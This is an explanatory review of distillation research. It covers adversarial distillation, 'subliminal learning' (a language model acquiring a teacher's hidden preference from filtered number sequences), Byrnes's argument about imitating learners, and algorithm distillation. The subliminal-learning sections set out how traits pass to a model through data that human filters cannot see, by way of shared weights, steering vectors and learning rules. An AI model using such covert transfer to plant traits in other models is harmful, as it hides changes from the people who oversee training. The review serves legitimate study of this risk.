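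Averaging also gives the student an incentive to ramble, because adding tokens can reduce the penalty for an incorrect answer. If an incorrect answer of 100 tokens has a total score of −10, its average is −0.1. Adding 900 meaningless tokens with a score of zero brings the average to −0.01. In other runs, students stopped after a few safe opening words. Limiting extreme scores reduced both problems.

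The ranking of the teachers is less certain than the training curves suggest. In the paper's final results, the students of the two improved teachers averaged 26.7% and 28.1% with the ordinary method, and 28.1% and 28.6% when the researchers limited extreme scores. These differences are small. On the competition where the curve stayed near 2%, the final results list 13.5%. A student that had already been trained further did better with the larger teacher, by an average of one point over four competitions. This fits the idea that the best teacher depends on the student, but the evidence that a strong teacher is harmful is modest.

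### Features the student cannot represent

A change to an image too small for people to see can make a network misclassify it, and a network that resists such changes is called robust. In adversarial distillation, engineers train a student on deliberately altered images, using soft labels from a robust teacher. More robust teachers often produce less robust students, and Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*.

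They trained 60 networks of each of four architectures and looked for training images that all 60 networks of an architecture misclassified once the images were altered. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for the largest architecture. Many images are thus too hard for a small network to learn robustly, although a larger one can learn them.

Lee and Chung's theory uses two features that reliably identify an image's class even after the image is altered. The student can represent only one of them, and a few training images contain only the other. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives the correct one probability q while the student gives it p. The loss then pushes the student's score for the correct class up with a gradient of size q − p. On an image whose feature the student can't represent, p is one half. If the teacher is unsure, q is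 also one half and the gradient is zero. If the teacher is confident, q is close to 1 and the gradient stays at about one half until p changes. The student can reduce this loss only by memorizing accidental details of that image.

Under the theory's assumptions, this memorization makes the student less robust even on images whose feature it has learned. Its error on new altered images of that kind is at least about one half, whereas with an unsure teacher it approaches zero. The confident teacher may be the better classifier, because it uses a feature that the student lacks.

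Lee and Chung tested this with two robust teachers and five methods of adversarial distillation. One teacher was confident about the hard images and the other was very unsure. The confident teacher's students lost an average of 7.2 percentage points of robust accuracy from their peak to the end of training, and finished at 40.7% under a strong attack. The unsure teacher's students lost 0.5 points and finished at 50.6%. The two teachers may also have differed in other ways, so a further experiment kept the same teachers and replaced up to 20% of the easy training images with hard ones. As the share of hard images grew, the confident teacher's students became much less robust, while the unsure teacher's students hardly changed.

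Across a wider set of published models, the teacher's robustness was negatively correlated with the student's. The teacher's uncertainty about the hard images predicted the student's robustness much better, and engineers can estimate that uncertainty before distillation by training a single network to find those images.

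## What passes between networks that start alike

Distillation can also transfer traits that engineers never meant to teach. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers that the other model generated. They called this subliminal learning.

### Numbers from a model that loves cats

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then use behaviour cloning to train the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite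 animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before training.

The numbers contain information about the teacher's preference, even though people can't see it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under idealized conditions, the instruction that makes the numbers most probable for the original model is the one the teacher received. When they searched for such instructions using only the numbers and the original model, the instruction they recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

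The filter removes words, but the teacher still writes some numbers more often than it would without the instruction. A student could match this by learning to write those numbers more often, without acquiring a preference for cats. The data fit that rule as well as they fit "behave like a model that loves cats", so something besides the fit to the data must make the student acquire the preference.

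### Why a shared start matters

Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its preference through a small change Δ. Let f(x; θ) be a model's outputs for a prompt x, and let J be the matrix that describes how much each output responds to a small change in each weight. Then

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J\Delta$$

The student reduces half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first gradient step, with step size η, changes its weights by

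$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)-f(x;\theta_0)\big)\approx\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$$

The product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta\cdot\delta\approx\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step can't point against the teacher's change, Δ, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher learned its preference in a single small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the preference fastest. A small enough step by the student then cannot weaken the preference, and usually strengthens it.

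In a toy example, the teacher and student each have two weights, a and b, which start at 0. Each model's output on number prompts is a + b, and its cat-preference score is 3a + b. One gradient step moves the teacher's weights to (0.3, 0.1), which raises its cat-preference score from 0 to 1 and its number output from 0 to 0.4. The student then takes one gradient step toward matching that number output. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, this step adds 0.04 to each of the student's weights, so its cat-preference score rises by 0.16 even though it trained only on the number output.

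A student that starts at (1, 0) has a number output of 1, higher than the teacher's. It subtracts 0.06 from each weight, and its liking for cats falls by 0.24. If it started at (−1, 0), its liking for cats would rise. When the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs includes the differences they started with, so the step could go in either direction. In a real network, the same weight change would also affect the student's outputs differently from the teacher's.

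In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for a network with two separate sets of outputs, one for a task and one that the student learns to match. The influence passes entirely through the layers that the two sets share. They note that the guarantee covers only an idealized single step, because the student's weights drift from the starting point as training continues.

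In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined what happens over a whole training run. Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to reproduce the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, even though it never trained on images of digits.

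At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the direction that would most improve its digit reading. The update leaned towards that direction on 78% of steps, but only slightly, since the average angle between the two was about 89.6 degrees. When the researchers removed the part of each update in that direction, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, while the student learned the spare outputs as well as before. Nearly all of the transfer therefore came from a tiny but persistent bias in the updates.

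### Models that share only part of their history

The derivation shows that a shared start favours transfer, but it does not show that transfer requires one. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between separately initialized models, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether it is, using Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and variants that differ from it in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both.

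Their teachers learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal and then wrote number sequences. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered sequences, while control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The researchers varied the training settings widely and counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control for the same pair of models. The table also includes results for OLMo-1B, a larger model with a different architecture.

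| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37 | 2.1 |
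| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain even the weakest of these results. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students exceeded every control. In simulations with no real effect, the count passed 586 only 5% of the time.

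The medians leave out students that did not exceed the controls, and they combine different animals. For dogs alone, the median was 3.3 points when the models shared only data order and 5.6 when they shared neither data order nor starting weights. When Tang and colleagues compared all students, average transfer did not differ significantly between these two groups, so a shared data order gave no clear advantage. Shared starting weights did help, raising average transfer for dogs by 6.8 points over pairs that shared neither.

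The large drop from 35.3 to 6.0 points fits the derivation, in which θ₀ stands for the weights just before the teacher acquires its preference. Only copies of the same trained model share those weights. If two models start with the same random weights but train on their text in a different order, their weights diverge during training. Tang and colleagues also repeated the original Pythia training on different hardware, with the same starting weights and data order. Transfer between this model and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on the text in different orders.

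The Pythia results indicate that a shared start strengthens transfer but is not necessary for it. Tang and colleagues found transfer without a shared start in every setting they tested, but shared starting weights did not strengthen it in all of them. In OLMo, teachers transferred more to copies of their own model than to models trained on other text, but sharing only the random starting weights made no detectable difference.

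With on-policy distillation, identical models had no consistent advantage over different ones. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model. The teacher's probabilities in this method include one for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer fell sharply between identical models and almost disappeared when the 160-million-weight Pythia taught the 410-million-weight one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore come from directly learning the probability the teacher assigns to the animal's name.

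A model's ability to pass on a preference also develops separately from its ability to acquire one. In experiments with number sequences, Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. The product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close the two stages were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer in Pythia. One intermediate version of Pythia-160M was a more effective teacher than student. A failed transfer between two copies of a model therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's number sequences carry no preference, because another student might acquire it.

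### How much the number frequencies carry

To find out what the student responds to, Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's replies. They then took replies from a model without the preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, independently of the prompt and the other numbers. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, this artificial data still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In four versions of OLMo-1B, it produced only 5% to 36%.

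Transfer depends on which numbers are frequent. Reassigning the same set of frequencies to different numbers of the same length reduced transfer nearly to the level of the controls in five of six comparisons. In Pythia, then, a student can acquire a preference for dogs because certain numbers appear too often.

The percentages for Pythia partly reflect the amount of data, because the teachers in this test usually stopped after a single number, while the artificial replies contained about ten. For dogs, the artificial replies produced 62% of the original transfer at full length but only 29% when cut to one number. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers among its replies removed most of the effect. Number frequencies alone can therefore transfer much of the preference in one family of small models, but in other models more of the transfer seems to depend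 on the order of the numbers or how they follow from the prompt.

### The steering-vector explanation

While it processes text, a language model represents each token by a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the instruction to love cats acts mostly like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. They measure the two vectors as average changes in the activations h over many number prompts x:

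$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(\text{cat instruction},x)-h_0(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(\text{neutral instruction},x)-h_0(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. When they added the vector to a model without the cat instruction, that model's numbers transmitted the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of its new preference.

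This would explain how meaningless numbers can carry a trait. One vector makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in a way specific to that model. When the student learns this vector, it reproduces the numbers and also becomes fonder of cats. In another model, the vector for cats shifts the numbers differently, so learning it does less to help that student match the teacher's numbers. The explanation also helps predict which preferences transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, the vector could not make the original model prefer the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences.

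Other results suggest that the explanation is incomplete. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared teachers given a steering vector with teachers given an instruction. Both kinds of teacher passed on their preferences, but only students of the steered teachers reproduced the vector. Part of the disagreement may be because Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the instruction itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from instructed teachers.

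Tang and colleagues found that, among 102 Pythia teachers, those with more effective steering vectors passed on more of their preference. The relationship disappeared once they controlled for the strength of each teacher's own preference. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors don't account for the whole effect. They also mainly studied instructed teachers, whereas the Pythia teachers had acquired their preference through training.

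Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights before making both the teacher and the student from it. This made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which supports the idea that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the preference. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, but the experiments by Tang and colleagues contradict that.

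### Which learning rules allow the effect

Changing the student's learning rule may prevent the preference from transferring, even if the teacher, student and data stay the same. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They also use Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transfer the preference, even when it reached a similarly low loss. They suggest that a few weights with very large gradients obscure the weak signal along the teacher's vector, and that Adam prevents this by shrinking those weights' steps. They could not reproduce another study's finding of transfer with plain gradient descent.

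Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia models, plain gradient descent with LoRA transferred preferences at least as strongly as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Its best step size was several hundred times larger than AdamW's, so some of the earlier failures may have come from steps that were too small. But the earlier experiments also used different models and teachers.

Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was also weak when the LoRA addition was very small or very large, and the best size varied by animal. Tang and colleagues likewise saw no transfer when they trained all the weights with AdamW, at any of eight step sizes. Training all the weights with plain gradient descent did transfer the preference, so LoRA is not necessary. But those students became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the result is weak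 evidence about normal training.

The effect can also depend on the instruction the student sees. Using the model's default instruction, Nief and colleagues trained a student to continue numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. When tested with that instruction, the student named wolves in about 50% of its answers to questions about favourite animals, compared with 13% without any instruction and 9% before training.

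Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's preferred animal even from numbers that students had trained on without acquiring the preference. Some models that had shown no subliminal learning began to show it when the researchers trained only the part of the student that converts tokens into activations, or added extra tokens to its instruction. The numbers had contained the preference, and whether the student acquired it depended on how it learned.

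### Human teachers

None of these experiments used a human teacher, so any conclusion about people is an inference. A person shares no weights with a network, and the person's preferences are not a small change from a starting point they have in common. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect imitating a person's actions to move a student towards preferences that those actions don't reveal. The transfer between Pythia and OLMo is weak evidence about people, because both models learned by gradient descent from large text collections and divide text into similar tokens.

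A person who loves cats and writes down random numbers will therefore probably teach a student nothing about cats, unless the numbers reflect an association the student already knows. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Ordinary prose contains many more such associations, which may be why other researchers found that preferences can pass between different model families through filtered text. If engineers want a student to acquire a human value, they probably need demonstrations in which that value affects what the person does, because unrelated behaviour may not transfer it.

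## Why copying a learner's behaviour may not copy its learning

A recording shows how a teacher acts at its current level of skill. If the teacher is still learning, it will act differently after more experience, and a student that copies its current behaviour perfectly may not change in the same way.

Suppose a game-playing program expects a position to earn it 2 points. It makes a move, gains 1 point and reaches a position that it values at 4. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, corrects the old estimate v with the rule

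$$v\leftarrow v+\alpha\,(r+\gamma v'-v)$$

Here r is the reward, v′ is the estimate for the next position, γ determines the weight of later rewards, and α is the step size. With r = 1, v′ = 4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the program compares its estimate of 2 with 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and raises it to 2.2. A student that also started at 2 but uses α = 0.5 raises its estimate to 2.5, and a student that no longer learns stays at 2. All three would have behaved identically until then, so no earlier recording of their play could distinguish them.

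Recordings of the teacher's whole development contain more information. A student can train on them by predicting each of the teacher's actions from everything that happened to the teacher up to that point. A student that predicts well enough might also improve on a new task as the teacher did.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a March 2026 post that copying a learner's behaviour can't in practice reproduce long-term learning. In his example, a deep Q network, which uses TD learning to estimate the value of each possible move, starts from random weights and gets better at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. A transformer, the standard architecture of language models, is trained on a recording of those steps to predict the network's moves. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The deep Q network could go on improving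 for another 10 million moves, until it played far better than it ever had in the recording, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

The deep Q network improves because its weights change. The transformer's weights are fixed after training, so only its activations can change, in response to its context (the record of play it receives as input). It would have to infer from that record what millions of updates would have done to a different network. Training finds the transformer that best predicts the recorded moves, but the student is misspecified if, as Byrnes suspects, no transformer of practical size comes close to reproducing the whole learning process.

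Byrnes concedes that an ideal Bayesian imitator would succeed. Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable rule and favours those with shorter programs, would discover the deep Q network and its updates, and would keep improving as the network does. But no real computer can run it. Byrnes also accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight updates. He thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or the same person after a month of studying introductory category theory, because its training text already covers that subject. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a new field.

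Byrnes says he is not arguing that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He also leaves open how much imitation contributes to today's leading models, and whether engineers could build a system that keeps learning by updating a language model's weights.

Some critics reply that the limit comes from the transformer rather than from imitation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a later layer can influence an earlier one only through the model's output. If each layer could carry out one update, a 100-layer transformer could carry out 100 updates in a row before choosing a move. The chosen move is then added to the context, but a choice among four moves carries at most two bits. A transformer trained by reinforcement learning would have the same limit, but an imitator with a different architecture might not.

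This limit matters only if no shortcut gives the same result as the updates. In linear regression, for example, a direct formula gives the solution that gradient descent reaches in many small steps. Byrnes's argument is strongest when each discovery depends on earlier ones, so that no method much quicker than running the learning process can predict its outcome.

### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to copy a learning process in this way. They ran a reinforcement learning program on many separate tasks and saved its complete learning histories, including the early failures. A transformer then trained on the histories with the loss

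$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

This is behaviour cloning where the situation is the current observation o and the history h of observations, actions and rewards on task n. After training, the transformer attempted new tasks with its weights frozen. Its context filled with its own attempts, so any improvement had to come from that record.

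In the Dark Room task, the student starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps to find a hidden goal. It sees only its own position and any reward. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. The student trained on fewer than 2,000 of these but learned to solve the others almost optimally within its context. In a water maze presented as images, it came within 13% of the performance of a system trained directly by reinforcement learning to learn from its context.

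Laskin and colleagues compared a student trained on learning histories with a control student that had the same architecture and context length but trained only on recordings of experts. The control student mostly failed to improve, because experts never demonstrate searching. When they filled the context with a half-trained program's play, the control student continued at about that level, whereas the other student improved until it was nearly optimal.

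The effect depended on how much the student saw. To learn near-optimally, the student needed a context that covered two to four episodes (complete attempts at the task). Students trained on 18 or fewer Key-to-Door tasks did not improve on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

The student also learned faster than its teacher. In one experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of the histories, and the student reproduced the improvement in far fewer attempts, though the teacher reached a slightly higher final score. Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation, because the context has to hold several of them.

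### Learning to learn or learning the task

*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation for these results. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is. A student can do well with the rule "if an earlier episode ended with a reward, go back to where it ended; otherwise wander about". The rule also explains why the control student failed. Every expert episode ends in success, so the recordings contain no examples of how to respond to an episode without a reward. The learning histories fit both this rule and a general learning algorithm, but the rule is much simpler.

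Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what the best possible student would do. If x is the record in the student's context and M is a training task, its probability for action a is

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,M)$$

The student infers which task it is in and then acts as the teacher did on that task. If the record fits two tasks equally well, and the teacher went left 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other, the student goes left half the time. If a reward then rules out the second task, the student goes left 90% of the time.

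A learning algorithm chooses its actions from its own experience. If x contained the teacher's entire history, P(a | x, M) would therefore be the same for every task M, and the best student would reproduce the learning algorithm itself.

The students in Laskin and colleagues' experiments saw much less than that. In the experiment that used every tenth episode, each full history was 2,000 episodes long, but near-optimal learning needed a context of only two to four episodes. In the main grid experiments, the teacher learned from 100 copies of itself acting in parallel, and the researchers saved each copy's history separately. The student therefore lacked most of the experience behind the teacher's updates, so it could not have recalculated them and could at best infer the task.

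Byrnes makes a similar objection with an example from video games. Someone watches a friend take 20 attempts to find a boss's weak point, and then beats the boss on their own second try. The observer has learned how to beat the boss, but the quick win isn't evidence that they have learned how to learn. Byrnes proposes a test in which the recordings of the teacher end well before the teacher stops improving. A student that had copied the learning rule would keep improving beyond the best play it had seen. Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers to convergence, so their experiments can't test this.

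One of their results is stronger evidence that a student can copy learning. It comes from a test with a ten-armed bandit, a set of ten options with unknown average rewards. The better options had odd numbers 95% of the time in training and even numbers 95% of the time in the test. A student that had only learned to favour odd-numbered options would have done badly, but the distilled student did nearly as well as its teacher, an algorithm called UCB. UCB picks the option with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger the less the option has been tried. The student therefore seems to have copied a real learning rule, but the rule allows a transformer to take a shortcut. UCB's next choice depends only on how often each option has been tried and its average reward, which a transformer can calculate from the record all at once.

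### Larger students and longer memories

Later researchers extended the method to more tasks. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million weights on 87 tasks in robot control and simulated industry. On these training tasks, the model improved over repeated episodes to nearly the level of its demonstrators. It also came close to that level when the researchers changed the gravity and viscosity in a simulator, but it could not yet learn substantially new tasks.

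The histories behind Vintix contain no actual learning. To save the cost of training a teacher on every task, Polubarov and colleagues mixed a finished demonstrator's actions with random noise and gradually reduced the noise:

$$a=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_D(s)+\varepsilon u$$

Here π_D(s) is the demonstrator's action, u is a random action, and ε falls from 1 to 0. The noise fades on a fixed schedule regardless of what happens in the task, so the data can teach a student to move towards competent behaviour it has already seen, but not how a learner discovers that behaviour. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a discrete version of this technique in a grid with obstacles. The student failed to generalize to environments outside its training range, which the paper attributes to the noise producing random variation instead of a real learner's structured exploration.

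Genuine histories can also teach a narrower form of learning than engineers want. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of tasks that change over time, warns that a student trained on histories whose tasks never change may learn to keep trusting whatever earned high rewards in the past. To learn to notice changes, the student needs histories in which old experience stops being valid.

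Ma and colleagues address the limit on context with a student that compresses older experience into a fixed number of memory entries and updates them as it goes. They tested it on a bandit task in which a long series of meaningless steps interrupts learning. A student with a short context and no such memory forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. The student with memory still matched UCB after 200 meaningless steps, although it had trained with only 50. In Dark Key-to-Door, it did better than ordinary algorithm distillation but worse than two methods that use extra information, such as the optimal actions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's weakness.

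*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) likewise finds that such students tend to inherit their teacher's inefficiency. Its own students also learn to predict how the environment will respond, and use those predictions to plan. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead gives more weight in training to actions that seem better than the teacher's average. Both methods add something to imitation, so a student that outperforms its teacher may not have copied the teacher's way of learning.

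In the debate after Byrnes's post, one commenter cited *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which replaces the transformer with an architecture that needs less computation to process long histories. The paper justifies the method by arguing that a student must approximate the teacher's way of improving to predict correctly. The rule of returning to the last reward is a counterexample, because it can predict well without approximating how the teacher improves. Byrnes answered that none of the learning curves in the paper's opening figure shows a student doing better than the teacher it observed. He had read only a few papers in the field, but the other results here fit his view, since students improve in new versions of familiar tasks and none clearly discovers strategies beyond its teacher's.

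### Copying the updates themselves

A student could also learn to update as its teacher does if engineers train it on the updates instead of the actions. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show this for a small transformer. The teacher estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of features and adjusts the weights w with a version of the TD rule. The transformer receives w and a record of the last 20 steps and produces new weights. Its loss is half the squared distance from the teacher's result:

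$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big\|w_{\text{student}}-w_{\text{teacher}}\big\|^2\Big]$$

The new weights, w, determine how the agent acts for the next 20 steps and then go back into the transformer for another update. The transformer's weights stay frozen, but w can change as often as necessary, so the number of layers no longer limits how many updates can build on one another.

After training on 5,000 random worlds with nine states and four actions each, the transformer controlled learning in 100 new worlds. Its performance stayed close to the teacher's over long runs. It also matched the teacher on a task unlike its training worlds, where it found the shortest safe path around a cliff. The transformer and the teacher fell short of the best possible performance by about the same amount, because the transformer had copied both the teacher's learning rule and the limits of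 the teacher's estimates.

Liang and Lai prove that training converges to the teacher's rule only if the transformer starts close enough to it. Their proof covers a single layer with a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of a transformer's context. In experiments, a transformer with a more common form of attention did not match the teacher. The method also requires the teacher's correct update at every training step, and engineers who can calculate these updates could run the teacher's algorithm instead. This is close to Byrnes's view that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out.

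Critics answer that the student would still have learned which algorithm to run by imitation. Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle if engineers can write down a family of learning algorithms that includes the teacher's. But nobody knows such a family for a human teacher or can record the changes in a person's brain to use as training targets. The student would have to infer the learning rule from behaviour, which is ambiguous evidence.

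Engineers could more easily add a known learning rule, such as reinforcement learning, after the student has finished imitating. Byrnes points out that imitation would then shape only part of the agent. A student that had acquired a person's values from demonstrations might lose them as it kept learning, even if the same experience would not have changed the person's.

### Notes and the linear algebra experiment

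Language models can get around the limit on layers by writing notes to themselves. Each token a model writes returns to the first layer, so later computation can build on earlier conclusions. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can pass information through a million layers in sequence. Byrnes says that 10,000 steps of written reasoning would not change his argument, and he explains why with a thought experiment.

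Suppose engineers train a language model only on text from before the invention of linear algebra, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further. He expects the same result if the context also contained the working notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and the model has to work through that whole chain in one pass through its layers, again for every token it writes. Any notes the model wrote for itself would only be more text, as unintelligible to it as the books. A human student would need weeks, but studying would change the student, who could then understand both the books and the mathematicians' notes.

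One critic replies that the model keeps the activations it calculated for earlier tokens, so it does not start from nothing at each token. Later tokens can use these activations much as they use weights. If the model has written a good explanation of matrices, the stored activations for that passage may already represent the concept. Byrnes objects that a token's early layers can use only what earlier tokens' early layers produced, so a deep layer's results can reach them only through the words the model writes. The critic agrees, but thinks a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers can process quickly.

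Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to learn in context on planning tasks modelled on rodent behaviour. The model stored intermediate results in the activations for past experiences and retrieved them when it had to choose an action. Its method matched neither of the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that a context can hold partly processed knowledge as well as a raw record. However, the tasks were far simpler than linear algebra, and the results don't show how many layers of new concepts a model could build this way. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a related gap in the theory, which is that knowing which algorithm a transformer runs isn't enough to determine how much of its context it must keep to reproduce that algorithm's updates.

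Critics also argue that reinforcement learning could produce the skills that imitation doesn't. On a task that takes days, a model that learns from its early attempts earns more reward than one that doesn't, so training favours writing useful notes and rereading them. One critic admits that this may be a very inefficient way to teach learning. But Byrnes believes that no outer training process, whether imitation or reinforcement learning, will teach a model with frozen weights to match millions of steps of real learning.

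Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. A negative result would support his view of learning in context, but it would not show that imitation caused the failure, because his reasoning applies to any transformer with frozen weights.

### New ideas in mathematics

Byrnes supported his prediction with observations of existing models. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests to him that models depend on concepts already in that data. Some people who do highly original work reported that models became confused and fell back on familiar ideas. Mathematicians seemed to agree that, despite their achievements, language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

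Mathematical work from autumn 2026 weakens the last of these observations. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

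According to Moshkovitz, the model introduced a construction missing from the existing literature and reasoned with it well enough to complete the proof. This is evidence against the view that models can only recombine concepts from their training data, and it makes the critics' case for learning in context more plausible. But one construction is much less than a field like linear algebra, with its many interdependent concepts, and we can't tell from a finished proof how many new ideas the model had to build on one another.

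The proof is weaker evidence about imitation, because the models behind it were also trained in other ways. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can reward successful reasoning that no person has demonstrated. The models' success counts against Byrnes's broader doubts about models with frozen weights, but it does not test his claim that a student can't acquire long-term learning by imitation alone.

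## Giving the student the teacher's inductive bias

Engineers rarely know how a teacher learns, but they can often observe how it generalizes. If the student generalizes the same way, the demonstrations don't have to cover every case. One way to reduce the mismatch is to restrict the teacher to behaviour the student can copy. Researchers have also tried to change the student by distilling a teacher with a different architecture into it, giving it practice tasks drawn from a chosen prior, or training it on human judgements.

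### Distillation between architectures

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small detectors everywhere in an image, so it can recognize a digit that has moved. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has separate weights for each pixel, so learning to recognize a 7 in the middle doesn't help it much with a 7 near the edge. Abnar and colleagues tested whether distillation can pass on the CNN's advantage. All their networks trained on ordinary handwritten digits, and the distilled students learned only from a teacher's soft labels for those digits. The table shows the percentage of test digits each network classified correctly.

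| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN without a teacher | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| MLP without a teacher | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
| MLP taught by an MLP | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| MLP taught by a CNN | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| CNN taught by an MLP | 99.0 | 95.5 | 97.6 |

With a CNN teacher, the MLP student closed about two thirds of the gap to the CNN on resized digits, but less than a quarter on shifted ones. An MLP teacher helped much less, so most of the improvement came from the CNN's solution rather than from soft labels themselves.

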